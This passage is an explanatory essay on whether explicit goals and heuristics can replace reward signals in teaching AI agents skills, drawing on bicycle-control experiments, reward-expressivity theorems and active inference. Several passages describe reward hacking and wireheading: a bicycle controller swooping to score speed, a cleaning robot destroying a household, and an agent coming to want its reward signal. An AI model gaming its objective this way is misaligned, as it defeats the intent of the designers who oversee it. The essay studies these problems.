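# Whether explicit goals and heuristics can replace reward in teaching artificial agents skills

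## What the question asks, and what a reward signal does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent (any program that observes a situation and acts on it) learns a skill by trial and error. After acting, the agent receives a reward signal, a number that measures how good the outcome was but does not indicate what the agent should have done instead. Training then makes actions that scored well more likely. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists backgammon, Go, chess, poker and several video games among the tasks where reinforcement learning has equalled or exceeded human performance.

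A designer could instead give the agent an explicit goal, which is a description of a wanted outcome that the agent stores and can compare with its situation. The designer would also supply heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide search, action or practice without guaranteeing success. The question is whether such an agent could learn the same skills without reward scores. A skill here is a reliable ability to bring about a kind of outcome, usually without having to work out how each time.

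### A bicycle taught two ways

Researchers have tried both approaches on a simulated bicycle. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) used reward. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing task. At each time step, the agent receives the angle of the handlebars, the tilt of the bicycle, and how fast these are changing. It picks one of nine combinations of a push on the handlebars and a sideways shift of weight. The reward is −1 if the bicycle falls and 0 at every other step. The agent has solved the task when it stays up for 1,000 seconds, about 2.8 km of riding.

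*It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) reports that the reward approach took 1,700 practice rides, after which the bicycle still could not hold a straight line. Cook also built a controller that tried out three pushes in the simulator at every instant and chose the one with the best score. When he scored uprightness, the bicycle balanced at almost zero speed, spinning its handlebars in circles. When he added a reward for speed, it swooped from side to side, because each swoop briefly made it faster. A reward for riding straight produced a very straight line and then a crash, since catching a fall means leaving the line. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

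So Cook asked people to ride the virtual bicycle from a keyboard. They found it hard and oddly backwards (to turn right, one first pushes the handlebars left), but those who improved reported much the same trick, which was to watch the lean and control that. Cook wrote the trick down as two equations:

$$\gamma_d = \sigma(c_1(\theta_d - \theta)), \qquad \tau = c_2(\gamma_d - \gamma) - c_3\dot\gamma$$

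The first compares the desired heading $\theta_d$ with the current heading $\theta$ and sets a target lean $\gamma_d$, which the function $\sigma$ caps so that the bicycle never tips too far. The second sets the push $\tau$ on the handlebars to move the actual lean $\gamma$ towards the target, and reduces it if the lean is changing fast ($\dot\gamma$). The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ need only rough tuning. The controller worked almost at once, and it steered towards a chosen point better than the people whose advice it was based on.

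The desired heading is an explicit goal, and the two equations are a heuristic. In the network the heuristic was just wiring, but for the human riders it was a conscious heuristic, meaning one that an agent can state and consult while deciding. The term implies nothing about subjective experience.

This is limited evidence, because only the people learned, not the network. They learned over many crashes, and the experiment doesn't show that their brains did so without something like reward. Cook also tried to have the computer find such a rule from its own experience, and reports little success.

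Agents trained with reward have meanwhile become much better at riding bicycles. In *CycleRL*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, the rule that maps an agent's situation to its next action, for a real 25 kg bicycle. In simulation, the policy kept the bicycle balanced in 99.90% of trials, compared with 96.43% for the best hand-designed alternative and 76.50% for a PID controller, a classical feedback rule of the same family as Cook's second equation. On the physical bicycle, the policy succeeded 95% of the time and the classical controllers always failed, though Liu and colleagues had tuned those controllers only in simulation. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) taught a bicycle robot to do wheelies, bunny hops and front flips.

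But CycleRL replaces the bare −1 for falling with a reward of five terms with hand-chosen weights: 1 for staying up, 3 for matching the commanded speed, 5 for matching the commanded heading, and penalties of weight 1 and 2 for large and jerky actions. The tracking terms outweigh survival because otherwise the agent might settle for standing still. Training took about 700 million simulated steps. Liu and colleagues concede that their method moves the engineering effort into building the simulator and shaping the reward, which is more or less what Cook complained of in 2004. Their policy is also goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes the desired speed and heading as inputs, so one agent can pursue many different goals. The agent learns how to meet those goals through reward.

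### One cycle of learning from reward

The mechanism is easiest to see with only two actions. Suppose the bicycle is leaning to the right and the agent can turn the handlebars into the lean or away from it. For each action it keeps an estimate of the total future reward to expect. These estimates make up its value function. Both start at 0. The agent acts, receives a reward $r$, and moves the estimate $Q$ for the action it took part of the way towards that reward:

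$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, the value Randløv used. The policy is to take the action with the higher estimate, and now and then to try the other one anyway. Five invented rides might go like this:

| Ride | Action | Outcome | Reward | Estimate, into the lean | Estimate, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | away | falls | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | into | stays up | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
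| 3 | away | falls | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | into | a gust, falls | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 5 | into | stays up | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

By the fifth ride the agent prefers the right action by a clear margin, even though a gust on ride 4 caused a penalty for doing the right thing. A single score is weak evidence, which is one reason the method needs so many rides.

Real falls begin several steps before the crash, so the formula needs another term. The agent compares its estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for its next action, rather than with the reward alone. Suppose that, one step before the moment in the table, the agent acts, does not fall, and receives 0, and its next action has an estimate of −0.75. With a discount of 0.99, the new target is 0.99 × −0.75, or about −0.74, and an estimate that began at 0 drops to −0.37. The estimate has dropped even though the agent has not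 yet fallen. Over many rides, these reductions reach the actions at the wobble that led to the fall. Sarsa(λ), the algorithm in the bicycle experiments, speeds this up by applying each correction to a series of recent actions, with less weight on older ones.

### Corrections, predictions and scores

The agent never received the right answer during those five rides. It came to favour steering into the lean because it happened to try it. Other teaching signals carry more information than reward does.

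A correction gives the learner the right answer. For example, it could supply an expert rider's push at each instant, and the learner would adjust until its own pushes matched. But somebody has to know the right answers, and they have to cover the situations the learner will meet. Liu and colleagues say they avoid imitation because the resulting policies do poorly outside the demonstrated situations, and good demonstrations of rare situations are hard to get. Records of expert behaviour can also mislead. When Cook analysed recordings of his human riders, the push on the handlebars correlated well with the bicycle's turning, but the causal relation ran the wrong way to be useful for control.

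An agent that learns by prediction checks each guess against its next observation. It predicts how far the bicycle will lean after a push, then looks. Nobody has to label anything, and the result is a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. But prediction gives the agent no reason to prefer one future to another, so even an agent that predicted bicycle crashes perfectly would have no reason to avoid them.

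Reward is the poorest of these signals in information, a single number for an attempt or a moment, and it asks the least of the teacher, who must recognise good riding but need not know how to ride. In exchange, that number has to do a lot of work. One can separate five jobs:

1. Defining success. A penalty for falling makes staying upright the whole task and leaves direction out of it, as Cook's stunt-riding bicycle demonstrated.
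2. Finding which actions helped. This is credit assignment, the working out of which earlier actions or thoughts deserve credit or blame for an outcome.
3. Making skill automatic. Every update changes the policy a little, until the agent rides without deliberating.
4. Choosing what to practise. An agent drifts towards whatever its estimates favour, and some agents compute an intrinsic reward of their own, for novelty or improvement, that sends them elsewhere.
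5. Forming lasting aims. An agent with a long history of reward for staying upright may go on pursuing uprightness after the scoring stops.

A substitute might do some of these jobs and not others. Cook's rule did the third job very well but didn't do the second at all.

### Three strengths of the claim

The proposal that goals and heuristics could replace reward has weak, middle and strong forms, and evidence for the weak form gives little support to the strong one.

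The weak claim is that no designer has to write a reward function. Silver and Sutton sketch a system that would support this claim. A user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns the request into a score computed from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction later adjusts the score. The agent still learns from a reward, although no designer specified how to calculate it.

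The middle claim is that scores are needed only to select among written heuristics. Cook's working method is a fair example. He stared at the ceiling, wrote a controller whenever an idea struck him, and tested it in the simulator to rule out those that only crashed. He used the rides to choose between rules, not to adjust individual pushes. But Cook wrote the controllers himself, and for the middle claim to hold of artificial agents, the agent has to write the candidates.

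The strong claim is that attempts need no scoring beyond checking whether the goal is met. For example, an agent learning to ride might be given a waypoint to reach and advised to watch its lean. After each ride, it learns only whether it arrived. If it didn't, it must work out what went wrong from its own record of the ride and change its rule.

A sceptic could say, with some justification, that such a check is itself a reward, 1 for arriving and 0 for not. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, learned from a similarly sparse signal, which stayed at 0 until the end of the game and was then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and its training is widely accepted as reinforcement learning. But AlphaZero used the result of each game to update the parameters that choose moves. Under the strong claim, the agent uses the result only to decide whether to keep trying, and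 learns by reasoning about the attempt.

Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as any process that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, whether it changes a network's weights or adapts to feedback held in the agent's context. By that definition, the middle claim describes a form of reinforcement learning, and the strong claim probably does too. Definitions therefore won't settle the question, and it is more useful to ask what the numerical reward does in each system. The CycleRL result supports none of the three claims, because its designers wrote and weighted every term of the reward. Cook's network runs without any score, but it did not learn, so it shows only that a written rule can encode a skill once somebody has found the rule.

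### The hypothesis that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in a well-known paper, *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and language, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". That is, an agent comes to have these abilities because they help it collect more reward. They reason that in a rich enough world, even a simple score is hard to raise without many abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff its rivals. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble might study tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. On this view, the choice of reward matters less than one would expect. The hypothesis is distinct from the idea that every goal can be written as a reward, about which there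 are theorems.

They add to the hypothesis a conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error to maximise reward will, in practice, develop general intelligence in complex environments. They give no guarantee about how much experience this would take. Their evidence comes from AlphaZero and similar systems, which they acknowledge worked in far narrower settings than the natural world.

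Silver and colleagues also argue that prediction is not enough, because it offers no principle for choosing actions, and that imitation of human data may be limited to behaviour people already exhibit. They also assert, without arguing the point at length, that an agent cannot learn at all over long or endless streams of experience without intermediate feedback. If they are right, the strong claim is doubtful for any long task. But an agent that broke its goal into subgoals and checked each one would be getting a kind of intermediate feedback.

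By 2025 the wording had softened. Silver and Sutton write that there is an argument that a single reward signal, optimised very effectively, may be enough for broadly capable intelligence. They then grant that a single signal does not seem to suit an AI that people can steer towards whatever they want. Here they give the fitness example, which brings back an explicit goal one level above the reward.

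Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) takes the 2021 paper's example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and points out that it could succeed by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Glukhov concludes that the robot would need rules in advance about what it must not do. This objection applies to the first job of reward, defining success, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a robot capable of all that would have plenty of intelligence. Glukhov also argues persuasively that nobody could let a robot discover "do not kill" by trial and error.

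The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the more searching reply in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). He imagines a designer who rebuilds the human brain around one learning rule: whenever something very bad happens, edit all the synapses to make it less likely next time. Ned, the test subject, goes camping in the Australian outback, wakes to a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The rule makes camping in the outback less appealing to Ned, as the designer hoped. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

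Byrnes concludes that the parts of an agent that form beliefs must not learn from reward, or the agent will drift into wishful thinking. Brains, on his account, respect the division. Early sensory processing seems to learn by prediction alone, several regions that help to compute rewards seem to have corrective signals of their own, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which issue the main reward, seem to do more or less no learning. (He also argues that one reward cannot serve every part even of the action system, with a songbird as his case.)

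Reward corrupts an agent's beliefs when the agent's own perceptions produce the reward, as in the spider example. Ned's alarm comes from seeing the spider, so not seeing it prevents the alarm. In the bicycle simulations, the penalty comes from the fall, so an agent that misread its own tilt would fall more often and score worse.

Byrnes also objects that Silver and colleagues blur learning within a lifetime with evolution. If "maximising reward" covers natural selection for reproductive success, then it was obviously enough to produce perception and language, and the hypothesis is trivial. If it means an animal learning from one reward signal during its life, Byrnes thinks the hypothesis is mostly false, because brains rely on so much else. He sees the same ambiguity in AI, where reward could be an outer loop that shapes the program or something the running program learns from. The paper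 is a little more careful than this suggests. Its discussion section attributes the newborn brain to evolution and the adult brain to trial-and-error learning on an internal reward, and it allows agents to learn from predictions too. Still, the hypothesis as worded fits either reading, and allowing learning from predictions brings the two sides much closer.

Byrnes is not arguing that goals and heuristics can replace reward. He considers reinforcement learning very effective for choosing actions, and he expects advanced AI to use it. If anything, his spider example is a bigger problem for an agent with an explicit goal. Such an agent judges success by comparing the goal with its own view of the situation, so, like Ned, it can meet the goal by seeing the situation wrongly. Whatever teaches the agent to act must therefore not change that view.

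## Stating success as a goal, a preference or a reward

An agent with an explicit goal and an agent that learns from reward both need a way to tell success from failure. In the simplest case, a designer can turn a goal into a reward mechanically, by giving the agent 1 on the step that reaches the goal, which ends the attempt, and 0 on every other step. With a discount of 0.9, each extra step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.9. A state one step from the goal is then worth 1, a state two steps away 0.9, and a state ten steps away $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The value function therefore also measures distance to the goal, and an agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value takes the shortest route.

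However, converting the goal "reach the flag" into a reward adds a trade-off between delay and risk that the goal does not specify. Suppose a shortcut reaches the flag in three steps but works only half the time, and otherwise ends the attempt. With a discount of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41, so the agent narrowly prefers it to the safe ten-step route, which is worth about 0.39. With a discount of 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.49 and the safe route 0.91. The designer sets this trade-off by choosing the discount, perhaps without noticing.

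A bare goal can also leave out which failures are worse than others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a small grid world with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't rank the failures, so walking into the fire is no worse than standing at the start for ever. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, makes walking into the fire worse.

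Even that reward didn't quite produce the behaviour Abel and colleagues wanted. The agent in this world slips sideways with probability 0.35, and the two policies they counted as acceptable are extremely cautious. Beside the fire, the agent heads in a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it forward. Over 50 runs with the usual reward, a standard value-learning algorithm settled on behaviour slightly different from these policies. With a reward computed from the policies, the algorithm quickly found one of them, as one would expect given how much knowledge that reward contains.

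### When a goal fits into a reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The rewards that interest them are Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the agent's latest step. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

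1. Completeness. Given any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equal. It never leaves the comparison open.
2. Transitivity. The ranking has no cycles. If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
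4. Continuity. If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in how good they are, by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the added step. It cannot widen the difference or reverse it.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function $u$, a number for each history whose average ranks the gambles. One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but to compute it one would have to remember the whole history. The fifth axiom removes that burden. If $t$ is a step and $h$ is the history that follows it, then

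$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The goal of reaching a flag fits this formula if $r$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0 on the step when the agent arrives, and $r$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9 on every other step. A ten-step route is again worth $0.9^9$. Nothing after arrival counts, because $\gamma$ is 0 on that step.

Other goals don't fit a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equal, because some values may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. A designer who writes a reward covering two such values has to measure them on the same scale.

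Independence rules out some ordinary goals. Suppose a designer wants a bicycle to go as fast as possible with at most one fall in ten rides. A slow controller averages 10 km/h and never falls. A fast one averages 20 km/h but falls on one ride in five, which breaks the limit, so the designer prefers the slow one. Tossing a coin to choose between them before each ride gives an average of 15 km/h and one fall in ten, which meets the limit, so the designer prefers the coin toss to the slow controller. This violates independence, which requires that if the slow controller is better than the fast one, replacing half the slow rides with fast ones makes things worse. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity. The designer can easily state the limit as an explicit goal, but no Markov reward reproduces the designer's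 ranking.

A Markov reward can also fail for a different reason, which is that it can't depend on the agent's earlier moves. Abel and colleagues give the task of moving across a grid always in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose the agent sometimes slips, so that it may land on any square. A reward that makes both "always left" and "always up" best policies has to make both left and up best moves on every square. The agent can then go left on one square and up on the next without doing worse, so no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

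A reward can express the task if the state, the agent's description of its situation, includes its previous move, since the reward can then depend on whether the agent has turned. Bowling and colleagues trace this type of failure to the fifth axiom and report that later work repaired it by similarly enlarging the state. Some attitudes to risk also require a larger state. For example, an agent that dislikes variation in its total score and has just received 0 or 1 by chance may want to choose the other number next, so it has to remember which one it received. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express such goals.

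These failures also occur in randomly drawn tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible as rewards, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task may be expressible in each of two environments but not by the same reward in both. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will work in may therefore be unable to write the reward, but can still state the goal in the same words.

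At the other extreme, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a case where the hypothesis is trivially true. If the designer wants one particular policy, the reward can be +1 whenever the agent's action matches that policy and −1 otherwise. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every situation, so the reward is a correction expressed as a score.

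None of these results supports the weak, middle or strong claim, because the claims are about learning and the results are about what a reward can describe.

### One number or several

Silver and colleagues accept in *Reward is enough* that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that a single number can represent a weighted combination of them. CycleRL's reward, for example, combines five weighted terms. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) reply in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* that weighted sums limit the solutions an agent can find. They recommend vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective.

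A weighted sum of scores cannot express every preference. Suppose an agent can ride a bicycle in three styles, which score 10 for safety and 0 for speed, 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and 4 for both. If safety has weight $w$ and speed has weight $1-w$, the balanced style always totals 4, while the better of the two extremes totals at least 5. No choice of weights selects the balanced style, even though a user who judges a ride by its weaker score would choose it.

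An agent could maximise the weaker score, which is itself a single number, but that score depends on the totals for the whole ride, so it is not a sum of rewards for separate steps. The problem lies more in adding up rewards than in having one number at the end. Bowling and colleagues add that vector rewards express more only by violating at least one axiom. How much that matters depends on whether goals ought to obey the axioms, and the designer who wanted at most one fall in ten does not seem unreasonable.

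Vamplew and colleagues also make a more practical argument for keeping scores separate when priorities may change. A single reward fixes how much each objective counts during training, while an agent with separate scores can learn about other possible goals as it pursues its current one. They also compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues one harmless-sounding quantity with disastrous results. They argue that designers will usually find it easier to specify several objectives than to find one number that captures them all.

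That may well be right, but it is an argument for better rewards. A designer still writes the rewards and the agent still learns from them, so the argument doesn't support any of the three claims.

### Scoring a prediction and learning from a score

Animals have no designer to write their reward. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. A video game gives points, but an apple provides only a taste, and the animal must work out how valuable that taste is. They suggest that the animal compares its current state with a desired state, called a setpoint, and computes a reward from how much closer an action brings it to that setpoint.

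Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the setpoint is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. One unit of water reduces the distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53. So the animal drinks first, and as its thirst fades, the reward for drinking fades too. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also form setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth.

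On this account, a goal generates the reward, which fits the weak claim. The agent still learns from that numerical reward, and something has to supply the setpoints and the measure of distance from them.

An agent that can compute such a number can also use it before acting. It can predict the state each plan would lead to, score each prediction with a fixed utility function, and carry out the plan that scores highest. Cook's early bicycle controller did this by trying three pushes in the simulator at every instant. An agent that learns from a received reward gets its number only after acting, and may not predict the world at all.

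The difference matters when something interferes with the reward signal. Suppose a bicycle falls over and its tilt sensor jams in the upright position. If the reward comes from the sensor, the learner gets full reward while the bicycle lies on the ground, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to this. An agent with a fixed utility function would give a low score to any plan that it predicts will end in a fall and a jammed sensor, provided its world model is accurate and represents the fall separately from the sensor reading, and its utility function refers to the right things in that model. A fixed utility function can still produce bad behaviour if it is wrong, as Cook found when his controller swooped from side to side.

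Byrnes thinks that reward maximisers and utility maximisers blend together in model-based learning, where the learner plans with a world model. A reader of *Reward Is Not Enough* commented that the essay did not cleanly separate the two. Byrnes replied by describing an agent that learns to predict its reward and uses those predictions to judge plans. At any given time, the agent's way of predicting reward is basically a utility function, and the part that makes plans looks like a utility maximiser. A separate routine keeps editing the predictions to match the actual reward more closely. Together, the planner and this routine form a reward maximiser.

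This seems right, and it implies that what matters is whether the editing continues. If it stopped, the agent would keep a fixed utility function learned from reward. If it continued after the tilt sensor jammed, the false readings would gradually raise the score of plans that end in a fall. In the same exchange, the reader asked how such an agent would avoid coming to want the reward signal itself. Byrnes answered that it would do so unreliably, at least by default, and noted that some humans are hedonists and others aren't.

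### Expectations in place of reward

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has the strongest theoretical claim to do without reward. An active inference agent has a model that predicts what it will sense, and it tries to avoid surprise over time. A sensation is surprising if it is improbable under the model. The agent cannot calculate surprise directly, so it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by revising its beliefs to fit its sensations or by acting to bring about the sensations it expects. A goal is then a kind of expectation, so an agent that firmly expects to be at the top of a hill will climb it.

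In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) mention a common objection, that an agent that minimizes surprise should shut itself in a dark room and stay there. They reply that this works only for a while, because the agent will eventually experience surprising states such as dehydration. The reply depends on the agent not expecting to be dehydrated, so its aims are already in its expectations.

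Friston and colleagues tested the idea on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must park on a hilltop but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. They first specified a desired distribution of positions and speeds, concentrated on the hilltop. They then added artificial forces to the landscape and adjusted them until the forces alone brought the car there. The agent spent 16 trials in this landscape with its controls switched off. Random pushes moved the car, and the agent learned the car's motion purely by prediction.

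Then they removed the artificial forces and switched on the controls. The agent still expected the motion it had learned, and it pushed the car to produce that motion, first away from the goal and then up to it. It reached the goal even against an unexpected simulated wind.

The agent received no reward and had no value function, but it also never had to find a way up the hill. An optimisation procedure had already found one by repeatedly measuring how far the car's distribution lay from the desired one, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the controlled environment involves an implicit cost function. The agent learned the motion in that environment before the control was removed. It also started with equations of the correct form and had to learn only their parameters.

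The experiment gives some support to the weak claim because nobody wrote a reward function, although the desired distribution served much the same purpose. It doesn't support the middle claim, because the agent had no written heuristics to choose among. It doesn't support the strong claim either, because the agent never had to learn from a failed attempt.

Later work on active inference includes *What is value*, which describes how prior beliefs can replace cost functions. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, however, the agent still needs someone to supply a cost function. It can then solve the mountain car problem almost immediately, without learning values.

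Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show how closely expectations and rewards correspond. They turn the reward $R(s)$ for being in a state $s$ into a distribution $C$ over the states that the agent prefers:

$$C_\beta(s) \propto \exp(\beta R(s))$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. For two states with rewards of 1 and 0, a $\beta$ of 1 puts 73% of the preference on the better state, and a $\beta$ of 5 puts over 99% on it. The formula can also be inverted by taking the logarithm of a preference distribution, which gives a reward as long as no state has a probability of zero.

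Preferences and rewards are not quite interchangeable. An active inference agent tries to make its predicted states match a preferred distribution. With a $\beta$ of 1, it would choose an action that leads to the better state 73% of the time over one that always leads there, which a reward maximiser would never do. As $\beta$ grows without limit, this difference disappears, and the agent chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. If several tie, it chooses the one that keeps the most options open.

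Even in that limit, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to choose the best action only when it plans a single step ahead. Over longer horizons it gives weight to all later courses of action, including ones it would not choose when the time came. Da Costa and colleagues show that a recursive version, which assumes that its later actions will also be well chosen, is optimal over any finite number of steps. It coincides with backward induction, a method that works back from the last decision to the first. (To be at the grocery store one has to drive there, and before driving one should put on one's shoes.)

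These proofs assume that the agent already knows how the world responds to its actions and which states are rewarding. If it doesn't, Da Costa and colleagues write, the problem becomes one of reinforcement learning. They say active inference can handle this case by having the agent update its model from experience, but when they wrote, it was still unclear whether the approach could scale to the harder problems that reinforcement learning handles.

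Expressing a goal and learning to reach it are therefore separate problems. Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward, which are defining the task and providing "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn. Their theorems cover only the first role. An agent that knows the way values the state ten steps from the flag at 0.39, but a new agent estimates its value at 0. If the new agent has four moves at each step, and only one sequence of ten reaches the flag, moving at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the agent first reaches the flag, every attempt scores 0. Restating the goal as a preference or an expectation would not improve those odds.

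## Learning a skill when only the goal is given

The odds of a lucky first success get worse with every extra step to the goal. Take a row of squares with the goal $n$ squares from the start. One action moves the agent forward a square, and the other sends it back to the start. Let $E_n$ be the average number of actions that an agent choosing at random needs. It must first get $n-1$ squares along, then act once more, and half the time it has to begin again:

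$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2 = 2^{n+1} - 2$$

A chain of ten squares takes 2,046 actions on average, and a chain of twenty takes about 2.1 million, even though the agent only has to keep going forward.

### A charge for every step

Researchers had concluded that when an agent is given only the goal, learning a task from scratch often takes exponential time. Koenig and Simmons showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993) that a small change to the task or to the agent's initial estimates is enough to avoid this. One such change, which they describe in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), is to penalise the agent for every action.

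Their companion paper *Exploration with and without a Map* gives the algorithm. Every action earns −1, and the estimated value of every action starts at 0. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, then replaces that estimate with −1 plus the highest estimate in the state where it lands. Since every reward is negative, 0 is higher than any action's true value, and trying an action lowers its estimate. The agent therefore prefers actions it hasn't tried.

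On the ten-square chain, an agent following this rule reaches the goal after 90 actions even if it breaks every tie in favour of going back, while the random agent needs 2,046.

In general, the number of actions grows at worst with the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons also prove that no agent that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on this rate in the worst case, although one that learns a map is much faster on some tasks. Their hardest example is a chain where each square has an action leading back to every earlier square. With 21 squares, any agent that starts without knowing what its actions do can need 1,540 actions.

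The penalty is the same whatever the goal, so the only thing the designer needs to know about the task is what counts as reaching the goal. That gives the weak claim some support, though the agent still learns from reward. The proofs also assume that actions always have the same effect, that the agent always recognises its state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, but a robot arm almost never passes through exactly the same position twice, so it has to apply what it learns in one position to similar ones.

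### Failed attempts as successes at something else

A penalty for each step discourages the agent from repeating what it has tried, but a failed attempt also contains information about how to reach other places. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, uses this information.

Suppose a robot arm tries to push a block to point A, but the block stops at point B. The agent stores the attempt with A as the goal and no reward. It then stores a second copy with B as the goal and a reward of 1 for the last step. The second copy is accurate because the attempt would have succeeded if B had been the goal. A value function that takes the goal as an input can learn from this copy that these pushes lead to B. After many such attempts, the agent can push the block to many points, and if its network generalises between neighbouring goals,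 it can eventually push the block to A.

On the chain, only one random attempt in 1,024 goes forward ten times in a row, but one in eight starts with at least three forward moves. Hindsight relabelling uses each of those attempts to teach the agent that going forward leads to square 3. If the agent generalises from square 3 to square 10, it has learned how to solve the task before ever reaching the goal.

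With relabelling, the agent learns only about outcomes it happens to produce. If a robot arm never touches the block, all its records show the block staying where it was, and relabelling them teaches the arm nothing about pushing. The agent also needs to keep the original records of its failures, because if it stored only the relabelled copies, actions that reached a goal by luck would look reliable.

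### One goal and no reward

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave their agent a single observation of the finished task and no reward, not even a 1 for success. Three of their four tasks used a simulated robot arm, which had to move a block from one bin to another, put a lid on a box, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, the agent had to steer a point through a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or in 400,000 attempts at the maze.

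The agent learns through contrastive learning, a form of learning by prediction in which a network must pick the true answer out of several candidates. From its record of past attempts, the agent draws a state $s$ and the action $a$ it took there. It also draws a state that it visited later in the same attempt, and mixes this with later states from other draws. One network turns the state and action into a list of 64 numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns each candidate future into a list of the same length, $\psi(s_j)$. The score for a candidate is the inner product of the two lists, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. If $s_1$ is the true future and there are $N$ candidates, training reduces

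$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_j)}}$$

With three candidates and equal scores, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If the true future scores 2 and the others 0, the fraction rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. (Liu and colleagues add a small penalty that stops the scores from growing too large.)

Once the networks are trained, their score for a future state is the logarithm of how many times likelier that state is after the action than it is in general. If the block ends up at a spot 10% of the time after a certain push and 1% of the time overall, that push scores $\log 10$, or about 2.3, for that spot. The networks never learn which futures are good. Together they form the critic, the part of the agent that judges actions. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for a given goal, with a bonus for keeping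 its actions varied.

The policy trains on many goals, all of them recorded states, much as in hindsight relabelling. But whenever the agent acts, it aims for the one hard goal. Methods usually set easier goals along the way, and Liu and colleagues expected theirs, which does not, to be "terrible at exploration". Until the agent first reaches the goal, the critic's scores for that goal ought to be meaningless, and the algorithm has no rule for exploring.

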